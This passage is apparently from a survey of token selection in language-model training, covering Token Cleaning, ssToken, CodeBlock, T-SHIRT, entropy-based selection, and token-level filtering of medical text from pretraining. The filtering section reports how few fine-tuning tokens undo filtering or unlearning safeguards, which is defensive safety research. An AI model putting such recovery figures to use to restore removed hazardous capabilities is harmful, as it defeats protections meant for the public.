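In a second version, which Pang and colleagues call self-evolving cleaning, the reference model changes too. They divide the pool into five subsets of 10,000 examples. The reference model scores one subset, trains on the tokens that pass, and then scores the next. It should improve as it does this, but a poor early selection can also make later ones worse.

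In *ssToken*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-ran Token Cleaning with its released code on four open models and reported whichever version did better. They drew their own pool of 50,000 examples from five public instruction datasets and trained the reference model on a filtered subset of 10,000. The figures are averages over ten general benchmarks, and the last column shows their own method.

| Model | Before SFT | All tokens | Random tokens | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
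|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.59 | 50.35 | 49.82 | 51.87 | 52.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.22 | 57.49 | 57.42 | 59.14 | 59.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.61 | 59.73 | 58.72 | 58.83 | 60.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 60.55 | 64.50 | 64.62 | 64.87 | 65.84 |

The selective methods kept 60% of the tokens, or 80% on the largest model. Token Cleaning gained about 1.5 points over training on all tokens on the two Llama models. It lost 0.9 points on one Qwen model and gained 0.4 on the other, which is hardly better than dropping tokens at random.

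Leaving out a random 40% of the response tokens lowered performance by only 0.1 to 1 point, so much of the training loss in SFT must be redundant. A fair test of a token-selection score therefore compares it with a random mask of the same size.

One benchmark also strongly affects these averages. On TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, Token Cleaning raised the smallest model's score from 39.5 to 51.4, while its scores on the other nine tests rose by an average of 0.4 points. TyDiQA scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, so part of the gain may come from shorter or better formatted answers.

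These gains are far smaller than the 16.5 points that Lin and colleagues reported for TinyLlama on mathematics. One likely reason is that the comparison is fairer, because the reference model's 10,000 examples come from the same pool that full training uses, although the filter that picked them still adds some outside judgement of quality. The settings also differ, since a general SFT pool has no large body of irrelevant web text to screen out.

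### Using the model's earlier state

To avoid the cost of a separate reference model, Qin and colleagues compare the model in its current state with an earlier state of itself, which they call the history model, and define the retrospective excess loss

$$\text{REL}(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{his}}(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i).$$

In all their experiments, the history model is the base model before SFT, so the current model replaces the reference model used in Token Cleaning. They argue that the current model can fill this role because it has already learned something about the task.

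The score measures past progress: it is the base model's loss on a token minus the current model's loss. Suppose the base model's loss was 2.5. If the current loss is 0.4, the score is 2.1 and the token probably stays in the loss, although little remains to be learned from it. If the current loss is still 2.5, the score is 0 and the token probably drops out, even if a good reference model would have predicted it easily. Qin and colleagues read a large fall in loss as a sign that the token is learnable. This is reasonable for a kind of token, because training makes only one pass over the data and the fall must therefore come from practice on other examples. But the rule may be slow to select kinds of token that the model has not yet begun to learn.

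It also cannot distinguish between tokens at the start, when the two models are identical and every token scores zero. Qin and colleagues tried making the history model a moving average of the current model's past states, but this brought no noticeable gain on such a small pool.

Their second score uses the model's attention weights. In each attention head, the weights that one token places on itself and on the earlier tokens add up to 1. For every response token, Qin and colleagues add up the weights that fall on the prompt and average the sum over the $H$ heads of one layer:

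$$\text{AttnScore}(x_i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} A^{(h)}_{i,j}.$$

Here $A^{(h)}_{i,j}$ is the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ in head $h$. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the model attended strongly to the instruction at that point. An older approach adds up the attention a token *receives* from later ones, but this favours early tokens, which have more tokens after them. Measuring attention to the prompt avoids that problem, since every response token can attend to the same prompt. Some bias may remain, because later tokens also have more of the response to attend to. A word copied from the prompt could also score high, although the model learns little from it.

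To combine the two scores, a program rescales the retrospective excess loss within each response so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. The final score is

$$\gamma \cdot \text{REL}_{\text{scaled}} + (1-\gamma)\cdot \text{AttnScore},$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$ by default. A token that has improved as much as any in its response, but puts only 20% of its attention on the prompt, gets 0.60. One with a rescaled loss score of 0.25 and 70% of its attention on the prompt gets 0.475. The mask then keeps the top 60% of each response.

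The ablation sets $\gamma$ to 1 for the loss score alone and to 0 for attention alone.

| Tokens in the loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.35 | 57.49 | 64.50 |
| Random | 49.82 | 57.42 | 64.62 |
| By loss score alone | 52.02 | 58.61 | 64.63 |
| By attention alone | 51.31 | 57.80 | 65.62 |
| By both equally | 52.50 | 59.44 | 65.84 |

On the Llama models, the loss score contributed more of the gain than attention did. On Qwen, the loss score performed no better than a random mask, and attention produced nearly the whole gain. Combining the scores worked better than using either alone on all three models, which fits the claim that they capture different things. But neither score alone has a reliable effect across model families. Attention from a deep layer worked better than attention from a shallow one, averaging 52.50 versus 51.63 on the smallest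 model.

Qin and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 4.3% over full training. The absolute gains range from 0.75 to 2.15 points over full training and from 0.3 to 1.65 points over Token Cleaning. The smaller differences mean little, because the tables give one score per setting without error bars and the ablation that supports the equal weighting used the same ten benchmarks as the main comparison. Selection made no notable difference on MMLU or the two ARC sets, which test knowledge from pretraining.

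The exact share of tokens matters less than one might expect. With only 20% of tokens in the loss, both Llama models scored 51.72 and 58.22, still better than with all tokens, while the large Qwen model did worse than with all tokens, at 63.40.

### Whole statements of code

Token Cleaning and ssToken select tokens individually. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *CODEBLOCK* that this breaks up computer code, where a token has little meaning outside its statement. For example, if the mask keeps only `qty` in the line `total = price * qty`, the loss no longer covers the asterisk. It then doesn't penalize the model for predicting a plus sign there, which would produce a program that runs but returns the wrong total.

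To see how often this happens, Deng and colleagues took 30,000 programming answers and marked the 10% of code tokens with the highest loss. They also divided the code into items, each a small complete computation such as an assignment, a condition or a function call. Of the items that contained at least one marked token, 92.3% were only partly marked. Marking those items in full would have taken seven times as many tokens.

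They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. One run trained on complete items around high-loss tokens, and the other trained on the same number of isolated tokens with the highest loss. The model trained on complete items scored 11.7 points higher on average across four programming benchmarks.

The gap is so large that fragmentation probably isn't the only cause. The first run trained on hard tokens and many easy ones next to them, while the second trained only on the tokens that were hardest for the model, which in code include arbitrary variable names and odd literals. Selecting tokens by excess loss might have screened out some of this noise, but the experiment didn't include that method.

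Deng and colleagues also give a formal argument. Suppose a model writes an item by always choosing its most probable token. Where it first goes wrong, the correct token had at most half of the probability, so the loss there was at least $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. If the losses over the entire item add up to less than this, the model must reproduce the item exactly. Training on the whole item includes every term of that sum in the training loss. But the proof holds for any unbroken stretch of text, so it gives no reason to prefer grammatical boundaries. The evidence for those boundaries comes from another of their experiments, in which they held the budget constant and either shifted spans of the same length off the item boundaries or added neighbouring items, and complete items again did best.

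Their method, CodeBlock, first reduces a pool of 300,000 examples to 30,000, favouring high quality ratings and unusual program structures. It then scores each item by averaging over its names, values and operators a tempered form of the loss, generalised cross-entropy:

$$\ell^{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}, \qquad q = 0.7,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the untuned model gives to the token. A token at probability 0.5 scores 0.55, one at 0.01 scores 1.37, and no token can exceed 1.43. With ordinary loss, the second would count almost seven times as much as the first, and a single strange variable name could decide the fate of an item.

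Items in the top 30% can also get a bonus of at most 15% of the score if later statements use the values they compute, or if they lie on the path from the program's inputs to its result. The final mask keeps complete items totalling up to a third of the code tokens. It also keeps 60% of the tokens in the surrounding explanation, which CodeBlock still selects one by one.

The results are averages over six programming benchmarks, counting tasks solved at the first attempt.

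| Model | Before SFT | All tokens, all examples | Random selection | Token Cleaning | CodeBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 49.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.0 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 62.5 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 57.5 |

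CodeBlock beat full training on all five models while using 6.9% of the pool's response tokens. More of that reduction comes from discarding nine in ten examples than from masking tokens. Random selection with the same share of tokens also beat full training on four of the five models, so part of CodeBlock's advantage comes from training these models less. CodeBlock beat random selection by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

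In an ablation on the smallest model, each of the two stages, choosing examples and masking tokens, was tested alone. Training on every token of the 30,000 chosen examples gave a score of 52.5, as did applying the mask to randomly chosen examples. Using both stages gave 54.2, which is 1.7 points more than either alone. Without the data-flow bonus, the score fell to 53.5. On the 3B model, a method that only chooses whole examples by quality and diversity scored 61.7, marginally better than CodeBlock.

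Token Cleaning left three of the five models worse than before SFT, which supports the objection to isolated tokens. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Token Cleaning kept 5.1% of the tokens and seems to have processed less text as well. On the smallest model, its training took 12 minutes, compared with 37 for CodeBlock. Including scoring, CodeBlock took 69 minutes, compared with 267 for full training. Random selection took 41 minutes, so this saving also comes mostly from processing fewer examples.

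### How much the instruction matters to each token

Token scores can also serve to choose whole examples, all of whose response tokens then count in the loss. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, start from an existing score called Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). It compares how well a model predicts a response $y$ with and without the instruction $x$. For a single token, the difference is

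$$\Delta_t = \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

and the score of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$\text{IFD} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right).$$

The score is low if the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A score just below 1 means that the instruction hardly helps, and the method treats such an example as difficult and therefore worth training on. It discards examples that score 1 or above because their instructions don't help at all.

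Fu and colleagues point out that many response tokens would be easy to predict whatever the instruction. If a response mentions a famous scientist and continues with "Albert", a pretrained model predicts "Einstein" whether the user asked for a famous scientist or for the person who proposed the theory of relativity. They used the small model GPT-2 to score Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of 52,000 instruction examples, and found that the instruction changed the log-probability of about 22% of response tokens by no more than 0.01. With two larger models, the share was about 28%.

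Such tokens distort the average. Suppose a response has four tokens with differences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.005 and 0.005. Its IFD is 0.70, but over the first two tokens alone it would be 0.50. The last two tokens, which barely depend on the instruction, make the example look harder than it is. In the extreme case, a response in which every token has a difference of 0.01 scores 0.99 and ranks near the top, although none of its tokens depends much on the instruction. T-SHIRT therefore averages only over the tokens whose $|\Delta_t|$ is in the top 50% or 75% of the whole dataset.

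T-SHIRT keeps the same direction of preference. It scores each example using only the tokens that the instruction affects, but oddly favours examples in which the instruction's average effect on those tokens is small. An example can score high because the instruction makes some of these tokens more likely and others less likely, so the differences cancel.

The second part of the method deals with unstable scores. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in the instruction made the score drop sharply. Fu and colleagues add random noise to the model's internal representation of each example 30 times and recompute the score each time. They select the examples with the highest mean scores, twice as many as they need, and keep the half whose scores vary least.

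A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.7 over eight benchmarks when trained on the 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 that T-SHIRT selected, compared with 42.2 when trained on all the examples. Fu and colleagues emphasise this 5.5-point gain, but T-SHIRT's lead over other selection methods was smaller. A random 5% gave 43.0, selecting by the original IFD score gave 46.9, and selecting the longest responses gave 46.8. On a Qwen model, T-SHIRT scored up to 57.6 and selecting the longest responses scored 56.9.

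The token score accounts for only a little of the remaining advantage. Adding it to plain IFD raised the average on the ablation's six benchmarks by 0.65 points on Llama and 0.30 on Qwen. With the noise test already in place, adding the token score raised the average by 0.07 and 0.13 points.

### The most uncertain half per cent

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, choose among long worked solutions, which can run to many thousands of tokens. Their high-entropy sum (HES) takes the 0.5% of tokens in a solution with the highest entropy and adds up those entropies:

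$$\text{HES} = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top } 0.5\%} H_t.$$

The idea comes from Wang and colleagues' work on high-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues interpret these tokens as forks where the solver had to make a real decision, so a high sum would indicate a solution that required many hard decisions.

However, HES grows with length because it sums entropies over a fixed percentage of tokens. A solution of 10,000 tokens contributes 50 entropies, and one of 5,000 contributes 25. If those entropies average 2 nats in both solutions, the scores are 100 and 50. Li and colleagues tested several alternatives by training Qwen3-8B-Base on a fifth of about 100,000 mathematical solutions and averaging its accuracy on seven sets of competition problems.

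| Solutions used for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 31.83 |
| Random 20% | 23.86 |
| 20% with the highest average over the top 0.5% of entropies | 25.96 |
| Longest 20% | 29.05 |
| 20% with the highest sum of all entropies | 29.23 |
| 20% with the highest HES | 31.34 |
| 20% with the lowest HES | 11.75 |
| 80% with the highest HES | 34.61 |

The average over the top tokens differs from HES only in removing the effect of length, and it loses most of the benefit. Choosing the longest solutions achieves about 70% of HES's gain over random choice. HES beat choosing by length by 1.1 points on science questions and 0.6 points on programming.

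Li and colleagues also sorted the mathematical solutions into three groups by length and compared high with low HES within each. The high-HES solutions did better in every group, with 15.57 against 5.50 among the short solutions. Length still varies within each group, and the comparison doesn't include a random selection, so it mainly shows that the low-HES solutions are poor.

Li and colleagues' experiments with rejection fine-tuning provide better evidence. In this method, a model answers each question many times and then trains on its own correct answers. They generated 32 answers per question and kept up to eight correct ones. Since the candidates all answer the same question, choosing long answers doesn't favour harder questions. Training on the longest answers gave 29.5%, on random ones 29.3%, and on those with the highest HES 30.1%. With two or four answers per question, HES led the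 longest answers by 1.3 and 1.4 points. However, the length results for these two settings are identical on all seven tests, so one set is probably a copying error.

HES seems most useful for removing bad examples. Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth of the solutions beat training on all of them by 2.8 points, and by 1.8 and 2.5 points in repeats on two other datasets, but Li and colleagues don't compare this with keeping 80% of the solutions at random or by length. Scoring also takes little compute, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose training data for the 8-billion-parameter model almost as well as the large model itself (30.20% against 31.34%).

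Li and colleagues also used HES to choose answers in reinforcement learning. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model generate 32 answers per question and kept half of them for the update, taking the correct answers with the highest HES and a random sample of the wrong ones. Accuracy reached 19.3%, compared with 18.3% when the update used all the answers and 17.5% when both correct and wrong answers were picked at random. A few uncertain tokens helped to identify good answers. But every token of a chosen answer still entered the update, as in the SFT experiments, so the results don't show whether the model learned more from the uncertain tokens than from the rest.

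## Filtering medical tokens out of pretraining data

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses token selection for the opposite purpose, to stop a model from learning something. Developers want a model that can help with biology research but not with building a biological weapon. Most safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, are added after pretraining and leave the knowledge in place for anyone who gets around the refusals or fine-tunes the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an earlier project that filtered whole documents, starts from the idea that a model that never learned the dangerous material is of little help even if its refusals are removed.

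Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. A small model would fail questions about weapons with or without a filter, so those questions could not measure the filter's effect. They chose medicine as a stand-in because models of up to 1.8 billion parameters learn a measurable amount of it, and because it is closely related to biology, which the filter should leave alone. Their definition of medicine roughly follows medical exams. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but leaves out public health, psychiatry and non-medical genetics.

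Their corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. According to their classifier, only about 23% of its documents contain no medical tokens, and in 37% of them more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. A document filter therefore has to either let many short medical passages through or discard a lot of non-medical text. In the documents that their document filter would discard, only half of the tokens were medical. Letting short passages through can matter because models can learn from them. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English pages.

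### From features to a cheap classifier

Filtering medical tokens first requires labelled examples, and none existed. Rathi and Radford obtained them using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a language model's internal activations at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as health, so a feature's strength at a token indicates what the token is about.

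They took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and had one language model describe each feature and another decide whether the description was medical. After discarding poor descriptions, they had 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are at least four standard deviations above their mean there. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens where at least one medical feature is active. This second rule is meant to label all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

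Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less. The classifier, trained on 8.2 million tokens, uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because whether "virus" is medical can depend on the words on either side. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum with a threshold, turns their combined representations into a label. On web text the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, while a probe on ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model, reached 0.812. F1 combines the share of medical tokens a classifier finds with the share of its medical labels that are correct.

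### Masking and removal

The labels can be used for masking or removal. Masking drops the loss on medical tokens but leaves them in the text, as Rho-1 does with the tokens it doesn't select. Removal also drops the loss, but replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input.

Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". Under masking, the model still reads the marked words, so it can learn something about catheters when it predicts "before lunch". Removal replaces those words with placeholders, so the model learns nothing about catheters from the sentence, but it has to predict "before lunch" from an incomplete context.

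Rathi and Radford compared both variants of token filtering with document filtering after fine-tuning their largest models to answer questions. All the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered model on one of these sets and on the medical part of MMLU, but matched it on non-medical subjects. Their scores fell slightly in biology, but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

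The difference is easier to see in free answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, and the document-filtered model also named food but made some errors. The masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with removal described botulism as a result of cell division. Across a set of consumer health questions, token filtering made answers about three to four times less relevant and coherent, according to a language-model judge. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

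### The price in biology

A filter can always remove more medicine by removing more text, so a fair comparison must also measure how much each filter harms performance on other text. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, varying each classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology text than the document-filtered models. They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, and token filtering hurt medical prediction more than document filtering did at every size.

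*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later reimplemented removal as a baseline on the same medical task, with less clear results on precision. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with no filtering. The last column is the amount of fine-tuning text needed to undo token filtering divided by the amount needed to undo document filtering.

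| Model size | Medicine, documents | Medicine, tokens | Biology, documents | Biology, tokens | Fine-tuning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 2.16 |

Token filtering raised both medical and biology loss about twice as much as document filtering did. Both filters added roughly three to four points of medical loss for each point of biology loss, so by this measure the token filter had a larger effect but was no more selective. That doesn't refute the original comparison, because Glarou and Jaggi tested document filtering at only one strength in these runs. A document filter strong enough to match the token filter on medicine might have raised biology loss more.

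### What the 7000-fold slowdown measures

The best-known number in the paper is a 7000-fold compute slowdown on medicine for the largest model trained with removal. To get it, Rathi and Radford first measured how well unfiltered models of different sizes predict medical text. The loss $L$ falls with training compute $C$ roughly as a power law, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$. They then took the filtered model's loss on medical text, $L_f$, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that same loss. If $C_f$ is the compute spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ the compute for the matching unfiltered one,

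$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $L_b$ is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the full $C_f$. The 1.8-billion-parameter model thus predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering the factor was about 30.

The exponent makes these slowdown factors large. With a hypothetical $\alpha$ of 0.1, a loss 50% above the unfiltered model's gives a slowdown of 58, and a doubled loss gives 1,024. These models trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, so compute grows with about the square of model size. The matching unfiltered model would therefore have roughly 22 million parameters, well below the smallest in the main series. The slowdown estimate probably relies on extending the line past the measured models, so it's safer to read it as an order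 of magnitude.

It is also weak evidence of how hard the knowledge would be to restore. The loss covers medical words that the filtered model was never trained to produce, so some of the loss may disappear as soon as those words become targets again. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, saw this in models of molecular strings. They masked the digits that close a ring of atoms, and the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two optimiser steps after those targets returned, the probability was 0.36.

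Rathi and Radford tested recovery by fine-tuning their filtered models on medical papers until the loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared this with undoing Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a fully trained model's internal representations of an unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. For masking it took 3 times as many, and for removal 13 times as many. Removal is therefore much more robust than masking, which fits the idea that a model trained with masking still learns something from the medical words in its input.

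The absolute amounts of text needed to catch up are small, though. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest token-filtered model caught up after 0.23 million tokens of medical papers, about 0.001% of its pretraining text. Their own method, which adds an update every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents, raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01%. Anyone with the budget to fine-tune a model of this size could train it on that much text, although matching the loss on medical papers isn't the same as regaining every medical skill.

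### When the labels are wrong

Subjects that are actually dangerous may be harder to label than medicine, and even the best medical classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford simulated worse classifiers by flipping labels at random. The slowdown fell quickly with the first few added errors and then levelled off, so a filter loses much of its effect if even a small share of medical tokens gets through.

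They found that lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it removes more tokens, was a partial remedy. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In runs of up to 521 million parameters, this moved the models towards high medical loss and low non-medical loss as they grew, but it made them worse overall at any given size.

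Crude labels for training the classifier did less damage than random errors in its output. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting classifiers filtered only slightly worse. A larger token classifier trained on a weak one's labels also became more accurate than the weak one, while a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate. This matters because the labels came from language models far more capable than the ones being trained, and developers of the most capable models have no better model to supply labels. Filtering also has to start early, since delaying it until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

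### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A filtered model that makes up an answer about botulism could still do harm, so a developer would want it to refuse. Earlier studies of toxic language found that models trained on less of it were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond properly, which gave reason to doubt that a filtered model could learn to refuse. If the same held for dangerous knowledge, filtering would weaken the safeguards added after pretraining.

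Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary questions. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

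One proposed explanation is that the token-filtered models only have to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic in context. In another test that supports this explanation, probes on small token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A token-filtered model may therefore refuse all medical questions but be hard to train to refuse questions on one medical subject and answer those on another.

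Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model should learn dangerous material so that it can refuse precisely. They put a special token before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions after that token and refuse them without it. They also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Over 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively (rank correlation 0.54).

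The two results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. Lee and colleagues asked models to refuse hazardous biology while still answering questions about ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford used general instructions with the medical ones removed as their ordinary questions, so their test doesn't show whether a filtered model can refuse medicine and still answer biology. The methods also suit different situations, since marking leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and assumes no attacker has the weights, while filtering is meant to help even when the weights are public.

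### What a topic label leaves out

The classifier labels tokens by subject, whereas excess loss and entropy depend on how well or how confidently a model predicts them. For example, Rho-1 would usually drop the ending of "pneumonia" because it is easy to predict, but the medical filter drops it because the word is medical, and would do so even if the model had never seen it. The filter's labels also stay fixed, while excess loss and entropy change as the model learns.

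A topic label is therefore only indirect evidence of where a capability comes from. Rathi and Radford would ideally remove the tokens that most improve dangerous capabilities, and they acknowledge that some of these may not look dangerous. Marosi and Antal show how much models can still learn from the data left after filtering. They trained chess models only on games without checks, then tested them on positions where the king was in check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move played in the game highest in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on games with checks. They had learned from positions without checks which moves tend to be good.

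The chess models had not fully learned the rule itself. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left checks in the text but masked the replies, and the model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Once the targets were restored, the chess models needed less than 1% of the data that training from scratch required, or up to 7.5% counting the steps that prepared the optimiser. A control rule that shuffled the correct moves took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so most of the saving came from what the models had already learned about chess.

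This also explains two trends in the medical study that seem to conflict. Larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts, yet needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. According to Marosi and Antal, the gap widens as models improve in general because examples of the filtered skill add more and more that the rest of the text doesn't supply. The same improvement makes those examples more effective when they are added back. They found that recovery took little compute in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they tested country capitals and the programming language Rust, not medicine.

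### From medicine to real hazards

Filtering out whole documents, rather than tokens, has worked on actual weapons material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and useful capabilities were preserved. None of these studies includes a comparable test of token filtering. Separating harmful from useful tokens may also be harder in some fields than in medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of offensive and defensive cybersecurity.

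Filtering pretraining data also doesn't control what information a model receives later. Rathi and Radford point out that document filtering failed in earlier tests when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge, and they worry that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples found with a search tool. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. *Position* (2026) warns that censors can use the same tools to suppress information.

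Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to alignment, where developers could filter out stories about misaligned AI or text on how they monitor their models. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. In an experiment described in the forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on a behaviour and removed the top tenth. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing documents at random.

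## Reinforcement learning on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy

The methods described so far select tokens from text that the model reads. RLVR instead trains the model on its own answers, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Wang and colleagues first measured where a reasoning model is uncertain, then tried leaving 80% of the answer tokens out of the update.

### A million positions

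Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, solve problems from AIME'24 and AIME'25, the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American mathematics competition. They sampled at temperature 1 and recorded the entropy at more than a million positions in the model's chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answers. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the positions, so the model was practically certain of the next token at about half of them. It was above 0.672 nats at only 20%. If just two tokens are possible, 0.01 nats means that the likelier one has a probability of about 99.9%, while 0.672 nats corresponds to a split of 60 to 40.

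To see which tokens had high entropy, Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included many connectives, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "given". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think the reasoning can take different paths at these points. This is an interpretation of averages, and a model that gives similar probabilities to "thus" and "so" may continue in the same way after either.

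They tested the interpretation by changing the sampling temperature separately at positions with entropy above and below the 0.672 threshold while the model solved AIME problems. Lowering the temperature hurt performance far more at high-entropy positions than at low-entropy ones. Raising it moderately at high-entropy positions improved accuracy, while raising it at low-entropy positions could make the model write nonsense.

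Part of this contrast follows from what temperature does to a distribution, as two positions with two possible tokens each show.

| Probabilities at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.91 and 0.09 |

Lowering the temperature at a near-certain position changes almost nothing, so it can hardly do harm. Raising it to 2 turns a 1% risk of a wrong token into a 9% risk, and a long solution has thousands of such positions. More informatively, the model did worse with less randomness at the uncertain positions and better with a little more, so it seems to benefit from keeping several continuations open there. But these results concern sampling from a trained model, and they don't establish which tokens to train on.

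Wang and colleagues also checked whether RLVR changes which positions are uncertain. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on all tokens for 1,360 steps and had the trained model answer questions from six benchmarks. They then ran the base model over the same answers and compared the 20% of positions where each model was most uncertain. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy changed most at positions that were uncertain at the start, where it mostly rose, and stayed near zero at positions that were nearly certain.

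A model can keep the same uncertain positions and still change which token it prefers at each of them, and the overlap in high-entropy positions doesn't measure such changes. The entropy of the certain positions changed little in absolute terms, which is unsurprising because entropy of 0.01 nats can barely fall any further. These measurements are a reason to try training on the uncertain positions alone, but they aren't enough to predict how well it will work.

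### Masking by entropy

The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only questions for which the model sampled at least one right and one wrong answer, since the advantages would otherwise all be zero. Each token contributes its answer's advantage multiplied by a ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. With DAPO's clipping limits, the objective stops raising the probability of a token in a right answer once its ratio exceeds 1.28, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer once its ratio falls below 0.8. DAPO averages the contributions over all tokens in the group of answers, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. It also lowers the reward of answers that run too long and drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model.

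Wang and colleagues add a mask to this objective. For a group of answers to one question, with $N$ tokens in total, they sum over every answer $i$ and every position $t$ in it, and maximise

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbb{I}\!\left[H_t^i \ge \tau_\rho\right]\, \min\!\left(r_t^i A^i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t^i,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, A^i\right).$$

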